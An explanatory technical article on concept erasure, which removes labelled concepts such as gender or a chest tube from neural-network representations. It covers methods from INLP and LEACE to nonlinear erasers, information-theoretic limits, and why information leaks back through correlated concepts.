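# Does deleting a named concept from a model remove the information? Leakage through correlated concepts

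## What does it mean to delete a named concept?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing one property of an input from the numbers a machine learning model computes about that input. The property, or concept, is something people can label, such as the gender of a job applicant, a smile in a photograph, or a chest tube in an X-ray. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a company that screens résumés and does not want its hiring decisions to depend on gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a privacy example, in which a hospital shares processed chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but does not want to disclose which patients had a chest tube.

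Deleting a named concept often takes one line of arithmetic, but the information may remain because a concept usually leaves traces in several places. A later part of the model, or somebody else's model, may use those traces. Researchers call the information that can still be recovered "leakage".

### Representations and named features

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that stage. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes 768 numbers for every word at every layer. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the numbers stand for.

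A single number in the list rarely corresponds to a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual units often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction for "female" is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which measures how strongly the concept is present. To delete the concept, an engineer subtracts twice the direction from the representation. This leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the same calculation gives zero. Setting a direction or unit to zero, or to some other fixed value, is called ablation.

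The label "female" can be chosen before or after the direction is found. In the supervised approach, a researcher collects inputs with known gender and computes a direction that separates the women from the men, for instance by subtracting the men's average representation from the women's. In the unsupervised approach, an algorithm finds directions that recur across many inputs, and then a person or another model looks at the inputs where a direction is strongest and writes a description. Both approaches produce a named feature, which is a direction or unit with a concept label.

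A feature's label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Barez and colleagues require that the feature predict the concept and that changing it change the model's behaviour in the matching way. Even a direction that passes both tests may be one of several involved in the concept. They give the example of refusal in language models, where researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often. Other structures that matter for refusal may be undiscovered, and deleting the known direction would not remove them.

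### Probes, AUROC and mutual information

Researchers usually check whether a representation contains information about a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. If a probe for gender is right 85% of the time on new examples, and always guessing the more common answer would be right 50% of the time, the representation contains information about gender.

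A probe's ability to read a property from a model does not show that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT by deleting grammatical properties from its last layer and measuring how well it still predicted words. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Deleting that property barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) was also easy for a probe to read, but deleting it cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%.

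Accuracy is a poor measure when a concept is rare. If 2% of X-rays show a chest tube, answering "no tube" every time is 98% accurate. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two X-rays with a tube get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two without a tube get 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an X-ray with a tube and one without, and the one with a tube scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the concept is.

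Mutual information doesn't depend on which probe someone trained, as both of these measures do. It is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all applicants are women, gender carries one bit of uncertainty. A column that always matches gender removes the whole bit, an unrelated column removes nothing, and a column that matches 80% of the time removes about 0.28 bits.

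*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses this measure to define perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited representation and the concept. A representation that is the same for every input meets that standard but is useless, so the definition of the goal also requires keeping as much of the original information as possible. Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, so in practice most researchers use probes instead. Some methods also target a weaker standard. LEACE, a widely used one, guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the edit.

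### Few labelled units, or a very large dictionary

Engineers delete named concepts from two different kinds of representation. One is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts a list of labelled concepts and then makes its decision from those predictions. For example, a bird classifier might score "red breast" and "curved beak" before naming the species. The designers choose a short list of labels before training, and deleting a concept means fixing its score at a constant.

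The other is the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a handful of active features from a much larger dictionary. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the representation has dimensions. For BERT's 768 dimensions, a dictionary sixteen times as large would have 12,288 features. This design is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

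A bottleneck has no unit to delete for a concept that nobody put on the list, while a dictionary may spread one concept across several features, which is called feature splitting. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found that a probe generally needed about ten autoencoder features before its predictions stopped improving. Most features responded to only one concept, so the labels were reasonable, but switching off the best-matching feature for "past tense" would leave the other past-tense features in place.

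### Three columns that give gender back

The basic difficulty arises even in a simple table. Suppose a company deletes the gender column from its applicants' records, and half the applicants are women. Three of the remaining columns, say degree subject, sports club and a past career break, each match gender for 80% of applicants. Suppose also that the columns are independent given gender, so that among women, and among men, a match in one column does not change the odds of a match in another.

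Anyone can now guess gender by majority vote of the three columns. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for any one column. Together, the three columns hold about 0.59 of the original 1 bit of information about gender.

Deleting only some of the three proxy columns leaves much of the information in place. The best guess is right 80% of the time whether two columns remain or one, and it falls to 50% only when all three are gone. The accuracy of a vote among all three also depends on their errors being independent. The vote would be right 80% of the time if the columns always erred on the same applicants, and always right if no two ever erred on the same applicant.

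The fairness literature calls this redundant encoding. The term appears in *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), whose appendix lists ways of discriminating that a good definition of fairness should rule out. One is to replace an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. They give the familiar example of redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. They also argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a user is gay, and cite an informal 2009 study that predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. The observation is older than the term. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro credit it to a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and colleagues when they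 reject "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring protected attributes.

### Four routes by which information survives

In a neural network, several things can act like redundant columns. Information about a deleted concept can survive in proxy concepts, in a form of the concept's own signal that the edit does not cover, or in unlabeled parts of the representation, and later layers can recompute it.

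A proxy concept is another concept from which someone can guess the deleted one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the names on résumés as a single proxy for gender, and a person's browsing history as a proxy made up of many weak signals. Sometimes the proxy is what the model is meant to predict. For example, chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so a diagnosis of collapsed lung makes a tube more likely, whatever else the representation contains. He and colleagues call this kind of guessing imputation, and no edit can prevent it while the diagnosis can still be read from the representation.

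The concept's own signal can also remain after an edit that was too narrow. If women's representations were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), in equal numbers, and men's were (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups would average (0, 0). A linear probe would find nothing, and an edit that equalises the averages, as LEACE does, would have nothing to remove. But multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a small nonlinear probe would still be right every time. A signal can also remain within subgroups. In tests on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies with occupation and gender labels, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that most erasure methods satisfied the linear criterion overall, yet gender stayed highly predictable among people in the same occupation.

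The unlabelled remainder takes a different form in each kind of representation. A bottleneck may have a side channel, a path from input to decision that bypasses the labelled concepts. If a diagnostic model passes twenty labelled findings and fifty unlabelled numbers to its final stage, fixing one finding at a constant leaves the fifty numbers unchanged. A sparse autoencoder has reconstruction error because its features never reproduce the original representation exactly. An engineer who edits the features and then adds the error back, so that the model otherwise runs as before, also adds back any trace of the concept in it.

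A network can recompute a deleted concept in later layers. Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the word itself was visible in the input and the deletion fell in the first seven layers, later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, probably because the word's identity survived the deletion and largely determines its part of speech. When the word was hidden and BERT had to infer it from context, later layers mostly failed to recover the part of speech. After a deletion at the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common part of speech.

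Language models also compensate for missing parts more generally. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a model with 7 billion parameters and replaced the output of one attention layer (a component that moves information between words) with its output on unrelated prompts. Across 1,209 factual prompts, later layers offset about 70% of the resulting drop in the score of the model's preferred next word when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer whose effect grew, and part from later components that normally lower that word's score and now lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of repair, also incomplete, for single attention heads in several model families. These experiments removed components, not named concepts, and McGrath and colleagues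 leave open whether individual features recover in the same way.

### Frozen and retrained models

The researchers froze the models' weights during the edit, so none of that compensation came from training. Deleting a concept and then retraining the model is a different operation, because training can shift weight onto the proxies.

Suppose past hiring scores gave men one extra point, and the three columns had no effect of their own. A linear model trained on all the columns learns a weight of 1 for being male and 0 for each of the three. If an engineer freezes this model and enters the same gender for everybody, the gap between men and women disappears, even though gender can still be predicted correctly from the records 89.6% of the time. If the engineer instead deletes the gender column and fits the model again, each of the three columns gets a weight of about 0.35. Men then score 0.63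 points higher than women on average, nearly two thirds of the original gap.

Econometricians call this effect omitted variable bias. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, base a remedy on it. They keep the sensitive attribute during training, so that the model doesn't use other columns as proxies for it, and mask it when the model makes decisions. They also suggest that a model trained without the attribute may be using a proxy if it reverses the order of two people of the same gender, compared with the most accurate model that uses every column. In the example, two equally qualified women who belong to different sports clubs would tie under the full model but not under the retrained one. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a related audit, which compares a column's weight in models trained with and without the attribute. In the example, the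 club column's weight is 0 with the attribute and 0.35 without it.

Freezing is not always possible. When a hospital shares edited representations, the recipients train their own models on them, and those models can learn to use any proxies the edit left behind.

Retraining can also restore the concept itself. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to mark names of people, places and organisations in text, then zeroed the half of its neurons that ranked highest for location names. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. This did not require proxies, because the data still labelled location names. The ranking of neurons is also open to doubt in at least one case. In DistilGPT2,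 another small model, zeroing the top-ranked half lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing as many neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

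## Can a concept be erased so that no classifier recovers it?

A single formula can stop every linear predictor from recovering a concept, in a precise sense. Stopping all classifiers is harder. It is possible in principle, with a loss that information theory specifies, but on real representations researchers can only show that the classifiers they tried did little better than guessing.

### Deleting one direction after another

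Early erasers relied on a person to choose the gender direction, for instance the difference between the representations of "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept. The classifier has a list of weights w, one for each number in the representation x. INLP then subtracts the part of x that lies along w:

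x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w

Afterwards w·x is zero for every input, so the classifier gives the same answer every time. A new classifier trained on the edited representations often still beats guessing, because a concept is usually encoded along several directions. INLP therefore repeats both steps until no new linear classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word representations, using the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which the researchers expected because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

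INLP can also delete more directions than it needs to. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Men and women differ on average only in the first number. The best linear predictor of gender is the first number minus half the second, because the second helps cancel variation unrelated to gender. INLP deletes that combination. The second number plus half the first remains, and its average still differs between men and women, so another round deletes that too. Nothing is left, although deleting the first number alone would have removed the difference in averages.

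Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that this mismatch is general in linear regression: the direction that predicts the concept best is usually not the one to delete. Their alternative, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game between a projection P, which removes a fixed number of directions, and a linear predictor with weights θ, which receives only the projected representation:

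min over θ, max over P: the sum of loss(concept, θ·Px) over all examples

The predictor's weights θ are chosen to minimise the loss, and the projection P is chosen to maximise it. For linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the single direction given by the covariance between the representation and the concept. Classification has no such formula. Projections are also hard to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE includes these averages in its search and alternates between improving θ and improving P.

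To hide gender from linear classifiers, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) deleted only the direction between the two groups' average representations. This single projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average representation. Linearly guarded means that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

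If all groups share the same average representation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor computes a score b + w·x, so a group's average score is the score of its average representation. Groups with the same average representation therefore have the same average score. Each group's average loss is at least the loss at that score (Jensen's inequality), so the predictor does no better than giving everyone that one score, which is a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, putting a small weight on the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant guess.

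Many edits equalise the averages, including one that maps every input to zero. LEACE is the edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the representation, among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, P keeps only the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part of x to subtract. For a concept with two values, He and colleagues note, LEACE removes at most one direction. The formula then reduces to

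r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-number example, LEACE replaces the first number with half the second, which is the best linear guess of the first from the second. The mean squared change is 0.75, compared with 1 for setting the first number to zero.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, could then predict gender no better than by guessing. An occupation classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was also about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

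The LEACE paper also applies its method at every layer, because later layers can recompute a deleted concept. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so the paper fits the edits in order, from the first layer to the last. Deleting part of speech this way from Meta's language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model depends on part-of-speech information that a linear predictor can read. It is still an open question whether a model trained under such edits would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

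### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose half the women in a dataset have a value of −2 and half have +2, while half the men have −0.5 and half have +0.5. Both groups average zero, so the value is linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But every woman's value is more than 1 away from zero and every man's is less, so a classifier that uses distance from zero can predict gender perfectly.

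Even a linear rule can extract some information here. If the groups are equally large, answering "woman" for any value above 1 is right 75% of the time, since it identifies all the men and half the women. This does not contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. Logistic regression would not find the rule, because its loss is lowest when it does not use the value. The value would not be guarded under the definition in *Null It Out*, which is based on the share of correct answers.

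Equal averages don't guarantee a chance-level AUROC of 0.5 either, as He and colleagues point out. If three quarters of women have a value of +1 and one quarter have −3, while every man has 0, both averages are zero. But a random woman's value is higher than a random man's 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to classifiers that work on another classifier's output. Suppose a model sorts the values −2, −0.5, +0.5 and +2 into "low", "middle" and "high" using the linear scores −x, 0 and x, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The probability of "middle" is about 12% for every woman (±2) and 31% for every man (±0.5). One threshold on that probability separates the groups, although the model's scores were linear and its input was guarded. Belrose and colleagues mention this weakness and credit earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues, who studied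 it as log-linear guardedness. It matters because services often return probabilities, which other systems then use as input.

Gender can stay readable within a single occupation, so *Null It Out* proposes training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. LEACE has no such step, and its fairness results depended on whether the occupation classifier was retrained. Before erasure, that classifier recognised men's and women's occupations at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198. The gap fell to 0.084 when Belrose and colleagues edited the representations without retraining the classifier, but only to 0.158 when they retrained it on the edited data.

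### Erasers for nonlinear classifiers

One way to remove nonlinear traces is to add derived numbers to the representation and then apply a linear eraser. In the example with values of ±2 for women and ±0.5 for men, the squares of the values average 4 and 0.25, and a linear eraser can equalise those averages. Kernel methods work with a very large set of such derived numbers without listing them. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the R-LACE game to a set of this kind. But the protection is specific to the kernel. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier findings that erasers fitted with one kernel did not work well against others.

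Other erasers use a neural network to find traces of the concept. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes IGBP, which trains a network to predict the concept, moves each representation towards a point where the network rates the possible answers as equally likely, and repeats with a new network.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to match the groups' entire distributions, not only their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, is still a projection, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Training adjusts the projection to minimise a distance between the groups' distributions. With the kernel they used, this distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. Running LEACE first improved the results, because the distribution-matching step was poor at removing strong linear signals. On GloVe, the combined method reduced a neural network's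 accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words from 100% to 51.8%, while the representations' agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

LEOPARD did less well on tweets, where the concept was whether the text resembled African-American or Standard American English. Networks still identified the dialect 57% of the time, compared with about 54% after two earlier neural-network erasers, FaRM and KRaM, and 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to the limits of a linear projection, which may have to remove many dimensions when the concept is stored nonlinearly.

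*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits each representation separately. The method is based on the idea that representations of real inputs lie near a curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits which leave this surface damage other information. MANCE trains a neural probe for the concept and, for each input, computes the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest. It then finds the nearest unedited representations and keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the main directions in which they vary. It limits each step to a fraction of the distance to these neighbours. After every eight rounds, it trains a new probe, since removing the easiest signal can expose others.

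Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 used 40 attributes of the celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset, each with two sets of control attributes that the edit was supposed to preserve. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a newly trained two-layer network minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the language-model settings, when the edit could lower accuracy on the control concept by at most one percentage point, applying MANCE after LEACE reduced average leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points. Adding MANCE to INLP reduced it from 15.2 to 1.8 points, and adding it to IGBP reduced it from 11.5 to 1.6.

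The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences between the groups' covariances. It stayed within a three-point limit in 37 of 39 language-model settings, and its leakage in those 37 averaged 0.1 points. Gender was harder to erase because it is correlated with occupation, the control concept. MANCE++ brought classifier accuracy on gender to within half a point of guessing on 3 of 13 models when it could lose one point of occupation accuracy, and on 12 of 13 when it could lose five. The surface constraint seems to matter, because a variant without it left 6 to 10 points of leakage across the language-model settings.

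These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the stopping round of each iterative method by its leakage on the same test examples used for the reported results. With 2,400 test examples, random error in an accuracy near 50% is about one point, so the data for a single model can't support a distinction as fine as "within half a point of guessing".

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) instead trains an encoder to compress a representation into 512 numbers, which become the erased representation. A decoder rebuilds the original from those numbers and the concept label, in this case gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder does not need to store it. A penalty on any statistical dependence between the 512 numbers and gender pushes the encoder to discard any gender information that remains.

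The table compares results for BERT's representations of the biographies. Always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time. Obliviator, which removes nonlinear dependence step by step, was the strongest earlier method. One version uses occupation labels during erasure, and the other, like the encoder-decoder, does not.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
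| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
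| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder-decoder | 54.7% | 72.3% | Simai and colleagues |

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested for remaining information by averaging five runs of neural networks from scikit-learn, a standard software library. Simai and colleagues instead trained a network with five hidden layers three times and reported its best result, which is a harder test for an eraser to pass. However, they also trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best trade-off between gender and occupation. Their method left more gender information in representations from other models, such as LLaMA, where gender accuracy was around 63%.

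They also tried other kinds of classifier. On the biographies, a four-layer network, a kernel support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar examples) predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On one set of tweets, where guessing is right 50.1% of the time, the network identified the dialect with 52.9% accuracy and the nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%, so testing with the network alone would have missed most of the leakage.

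A statistical test that did not rely on a classifier also found leakage. Simai and colleagues checked for dependence between the erased representation and the dialect in 20 samples from each of two sets of tweets, using a test with a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test found no dependence. With 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of the 20 samples from one set and 10 of the 20 from the other. The remaining signal is weak, but someone with enough data could detect it.

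Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can do better without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in an encrypted form that no practical classifier or erasure method could detect.

### The price of perfect erasure

If the mutual information between the edited representation and the concept is zero, no classifier of any kind can beat guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows how much other information can survive such an edit. Call the original representation X, the concept A and the edited representation Z. The eraser sees only X, so everything Z reveals about the concept comes from X. The information that Z keeps about X then splits into two parts:

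I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

The term I(Z;A) is leakage, and I(Z;X|A) is the information Z adds about the input when the concept is already known. The second term can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about the input given the concept. So with zero leakage, Z keeps at most H(X|A) bits about the input.

Identifying one of eight equally likely words (king, queen, uncle, aunt, actor, actress, waiter and waitress) takes 3 bits. Once the gender is known, four words remain and identifying one takes 2 bits, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 2 bits. It can keep all 2 bits and still remove all information about gender by giving both words in each pair the same code, so that "king" and "queen" share one code, "uncle" and "aunt" another, and so on.

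Rearranging the equation gives the least leakage possible when an eraser keeps u bits:

leakage ≥ u − H(X|A)

Keeping 2.5 bits of the eight words must therefore leak at least 0.5 bits. An eraser can achieve this minimum by merging king with queen and uncle with aunt, and leaving the other four words alone. The resulting code determines the gender half the time and gives no information about it otherwise. Blanking out one word in six at random also keeps 2.5 bits, but leaks 0.83. Information theorists use the term privacy funnel for the smallest achievable leakage as a function of the information kept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls it the erasure funnel. For 2.5 bits, the general bounds place it between 0.5 and 0.83.

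*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that there are finitely many representations, that they outnumber the concept values, and that none occurs in more than one group. Each representation therefore determines the concept, as the words above determine gender. The proposed eraser reaches the limit when the representations can be relabelled so that every group has the same probability distribution. If the four female words were equally likely but "king" made up most of the male ones, a perfect eraser would still exist, but it would have to keep less information than H(X|A).

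In tests on artificial data with matching groups, this eraser reached the limit with no measurable leakage. INLP and LEACE kept plenty of information but leaked, while FaRM and KRaM leaked little but lost much of the other information. Real representations are harder because their probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated from samples. On GloVe and representations from an OpenAI text model, the eraser leaked less than the other methods but still leaked some.

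The number of bits kept also doesn't measure meaning. Pairing "king" with "waitress" and "uncle" with "actress" would keep 2 bits just as well, and the method allows any such pairing when the words in each group are equally likely. Those codes would be much less useful to a later classifier that detects whether a text is about royalty.

Simai and colleagues aim for the same limit with an encoder-decoder. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds every input X exactly and the code is fully independent of the concept A, then the code keeps H(X|A) bits. Their proof assumes that everything else in the representation is statistically independent of the concept. Biographies violate that assumption because occupation is evidence about gender, so any representation that keeps the occupation in full must reveal something about gender.

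## What happens when the concept is correlated with what must be kept?

When a concept is correlated with information a representation must keep, erasing the concept does more damage and the usual leakage tests are less reliable. He and colleagues studied both effects with shared chest X-rays, where the diagnosis of a collapsed lung is the permitted label and the chest tube is the concept to delete.

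A recipient can infer the tube from the diagnosis alone, which is imputation, or use conditional leakage, which is whatever the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital that has agreed to share the diagnosis has to accept imputation, so its eraser should target conditional leakage.

The distinction comes from research on attacks that use a trained model to infer a person's missing attribute. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared such attacks with guesses made from population statistics alone. For Texas hospital records, they checked the 100 patients that each method rated most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker with 5,000 other records from the same population was correct for 62% of them without the model, 60% by querying the model and 64% by inspecting its internals. With only 50 other records,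 the figures were 24%, 33% and 50%. The model therefore helped little when the attacker already knew the population well, but a lot when the attacker did not.

### How much the permitted label gives away

He and colleagues measure the association between label and concept as β, the difference in the rate of the permitted label between the two concept groups. In their X-ray data, 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube show a collapsed lung (88%), compared with 1,943 of the 17,814 without one (11%), so β is about 0.77.

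Suppose an attacker gives every patient with a collapsed lung a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Let π₁ be the rate of collapsed lungs among patients with a tube and π₀ the rate among the others. A random patient with a tube scores higher than a random patient without one with probability π₁(1 − π₀), and lower with probability (1 − π₁)π₀. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

1/2 + (π₁ − π₀)/2 = 1/2 + β/2

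If β is negative, the attacker reverses the scores. The best AUROC the attacker can get from the label alone is therefore 1/2 + |β|/2, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. For the X-rays, this ceiling is 0.886.

If a representation contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides, no attacker can exceed the ceiling, so an AUROC above it proves conditional leakage. An AUROC below the ceiling doesn't rule it out, because an attacker may rank patients with different diagnoses poorly and still rank patients with the same diagnosis well.

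Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from a comparison of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their system transmits representations of face photographs, with smiling as the permitted label and gender as the concept to hide. An attacker predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, while the best guess from the smile label alone was right 58.0% of the time. They concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the smile prediction did, but a score below the label-only figure can't establish that. The system may still have little conditional leakage, because it fits a separate LEACE edit for each value of the label.

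Imputation can be substantial even when the connection is not obvious. Simai and colleagues sorted language model prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call the information that the label itself reveals "fundamental leakage". They found a correlation of −0.31 between the labels "attractive" and "male" in a set of face photographs, so a service that only rates attractiveness also obtains some information about gender.

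Stadler and colleagues also proved that a useful representation usually reveals more than its label does. They assume that the label is never completely certain from the input, as with subjective labels such as "attractive". Any representation that helps to predict the label must then reveal more about some other attribute than the label does. In experiments with 12 face attributes, they trained networks to hide whichever attribute leaked most. That attribute became harder to infer, but in every case an attacker could find another that leaked. The theorem does not establish which attribute will leak or whether it will be a sensitive one, so it leaves open whether an eraser can hide one chosen concept.

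### Why erasing from the whole population leaves conditional leakage

LEACE makes the average representation of patients with a tube equal to that of patients without one, across the whole population. Consider a representation with two numbers: d, which is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for others, and t, which is 1 for patients with a tube and 0 for others. Half the patients have a tube. Of those, 80% have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of the rest, so β is 0.6.

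The average representation is (0.8, 1) for patients with a tube and (0.2, 0) for the others. LEACE makes the second number constant and replaces the first with d − 0.6t + 0.3, which takes these values:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Collapsed lung | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Patients with and without a tube now both average 0.5, so the tube is linearly guarded. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score exactly 0.6 lower. The first number used to contain only the diagnosis, and LEACE added information about the tube to it to cancel the difference in diagnosis rates between the two groups.

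This follows from the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance between a representation x and the tube t into a part within diagnosis groups and a part between them:

Cov(x, t) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The share of patients with a collapsed lung is q. For those patients, c₁ is the covariance of x and t, ρ₁ is the rate of tubes, and μ₁ is the average representation. The same quantities for the other patients are c₀, ρ₀, and μ₀.

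Linear guardedness requires the left side to be zero. If diagnosis and tube are associated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is not zero. Then either μ₁ equals μ₀ and no linear predictor can use the representation to predict the diagnosis, or c₀ and c₁ are not both zero and a linear predictor can still detect the tube in at least one diagnosis group. In the example, the last term is 0.096 for the edited first number, and c₀ and c₁ are both −0.096.

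The result applies to every eraser that achieves linear guardedness over the whole population. LEACE can leave conditional leakage even when the label and the concept are independent, because it removes only one direction, and the tube may shift the representation in different directions in the two diagnosis groups.

A perfect nonlinear eraser has the same problem. Suppose the edited representation is independent of the tube and has no conditional leakage, but still contains information about the diagnosis. Patients with a tube include more collapsed lungs, so their representations would have a different distribution from those of other patients, which contradicts the independence. When β is not zero, even perfect erasure in the sense of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* must either remove all information about the permitted label or leave conditional leakage. Fairness researchers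 call this the conflict between independence and separation.

Conditional leakage can also be total when β is zero. Suppose diagnosis and tube are independent coin flips, and the representation is 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise (the XOR function). It equals 1 for half the patients with a tube and half the patients without one, so on its own it reveals nothing about the tube. But if we know that a patient has no collapsed lung, a 1 means the patient has a tube and a 0 means they don't.

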